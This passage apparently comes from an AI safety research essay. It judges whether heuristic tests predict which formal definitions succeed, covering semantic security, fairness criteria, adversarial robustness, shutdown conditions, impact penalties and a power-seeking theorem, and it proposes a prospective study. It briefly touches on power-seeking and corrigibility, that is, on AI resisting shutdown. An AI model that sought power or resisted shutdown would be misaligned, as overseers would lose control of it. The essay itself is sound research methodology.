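*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* suggests trusting discouraging results about ideal models more than encouraging ones. Something that is possible for perfectly rational agents may still be impossible for real ones, but if alignment is hard even for perfectly rational agents, it should be at least as hard in the real world. This reasoning is sensible when being ideal only makes the task easier. It doesn't work for power-seeking, where an ideal agent is more dangerous than a less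 rational one, so discouraging results about ideal agents might not apply to the agents we have.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "yes" means a definition passed the test as far as anyone could have known when it was proposed. A question mark means nobody had checked or the answer is unclear.

| Definition | No trivial satisfier | Agreement | Three unlike uses | Tried to break it | Exposed faults | Practitioners' problem | Same mechanism | What happened |
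|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic security (1982–84) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed the field |
| Authenticated encryption (about 2000) | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Widely used |
| Fairness criteria (as of 2016) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Useful together, but not alone |
| Specifications of verified systems (before 2017) | ? | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No protocol bugs found, but gaps elsewhere |
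| Small-change robustness (2013–17) | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | No | No | Useful for science, lock-in in security |
| Shutdown conditions (2015) | Yes | ? | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Still unsolved |
| Impact penalties (2018) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | ? | Useful ideas, little practical use |
| Power-seeking theorem (2019) | ? | ? | ? | No | No | No | No | Led to a broader theorem |

Checking whether a useless system could trivially satisfy a definition doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The fairness criteria can obviously be satisfied this way and were still useful. Robustness to small changes can't, because it also requires correct answers, and a classifier that labels every image a cat never changes its answer but is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10. The check is still worth doing, but it mostly finds definitions that don't require usefulness, and robustness had a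 different problem.

Exposing faults doesn't separate the two definitions either. Athalye and his colleagues used the small-change definition to break seven defences, at least partially, a record as good as authenticated encryption's. But those defences failed at a task that came from the definition itself, whereas the NSA's scheme failed at something its users would have wanted even if they had never heard of the definition of authenticated encryption. The test would probably be better if it were limited to faults like the NSA scheme's.

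Few people had tried three very different uses, so the cases provide almost no evidence about Wentworth's advice. The impact penalties came closest, with sushi, a vase and a box, but all three were in tiny gridworlds and were probably too similar to count. Agreement is also hard to assess as a sign that a definition will work, because semantic security is the only clear success. For fairness, disagreement showed that people had been using one word for several goals.

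Trying to break a definition may help more with preventing lock-in than with predicting whether the definition will work. The researchers who proposed the shutdown conditions and the impact penalties published counterexamples to their own formulas, and nobody seems to have mistaken either for a finished solution. Robustness researchers spent years breaking each other's defences before many of them examined the definition they were using. This is weak evidence, because it includes only one case of lock-in.

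Only the question about practitioners cleanly separates the first four rows from the last four. The question about mechanism nearly does, but two of its answers are unclear.

### Reasons to distrust the table

A perfect separation is less impressive with only eight cases. Suppose a test has nothing to do with success, and someone gives "yes" to four of the eight definitions at random. There are 70 ways to do this, and one of them picks out exactly the first four. With seven such tests, the chance that at least one of them does so is

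$$1 - \left(\tfrac{69}{70}\right)^7 \approx 10\%.$$

The two definitions from cryptography are also closely related. If we count them as one, the chance rises to about 18%.

The marks also depend on hindsight. In 1982, a sceptic could easily have said that practitioners didn't need semantic security, since Goldwasser and Micali were partly trying to play poker over the telephone, though the need seems obvious now. In 2013, someone could have said that practitioners did need small-change robustness, because people were already trying to get past spam filters. Someone who didn't know how the definitions turned out might well have given both answers, and the marks would then no longer separate the definitions that worked from those that didn't.

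Most of these cases are well known because something went obviously right or wrong. They leave out forgotten definitions, which are presumably far more numerous. If most of the forgotten ones also came from practitioners' problems, the test would be nearly useless. Entity authentication, for example, was a popular problem but not a very useful one.

Cryptographers also got quick feedback from attackers, at least on simple schemes, so a flawed definition had a good chance of being repaired before anyone judged the result. Some of what looks like skill at choosing definitions in the first two rows may just be fast repair. Nobody can test a definition of corrigibility by attacking a corrigible superintelligence. Altair points out that cosmologists worked out a precise theory of the early universe without being able to experiment on it. But they could at least check their theory against telescope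 observations.

The test about practitioners has a more basic problem for AI safety. It rules out every attempt to prepare for dangers from machines that don't exist yet, because no practitioner can be facing those dangers. It would also have ruled out the theory of quantum computing. Failing the test is better understood as a sign that mistakes will take longer to find than as a reason to give up.

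### Testing the tests in advance

In a fairer study, researchers would record how each definition scored on the tests before anyone knew the outcomes. They could take every safety definition proposed at a few conferences in one year, including the dull ones, and ask people outside each author's group to do the scoring. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as success. One reasonable criterion is that within five years, someone other than the authors has used the definition to find a fault in a real system or to build something that people use. Counting citations would be easier, but it would favor definitions that people keep using because they are already established.

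This would take a long time and many definitions. Suppose half of the definitions that pass a test turn out to be productive, compared with a quarter of those that fail. Researchers would need about 60 that pass and 60 that fail to have a good chance of showing that the difference wasn't luck. They could get a quicker but less reliable answer by taking definitions from old conference papers, removing the names, and asking people who don't know the field's history to grade them.

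Recording how each project changes would also help. Wentworth wrote that when theory moves faster than expected and practice moves slower, it may be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality. Researchers can notice this only if they wrote down at the start how fast they expected theory and practice to move.
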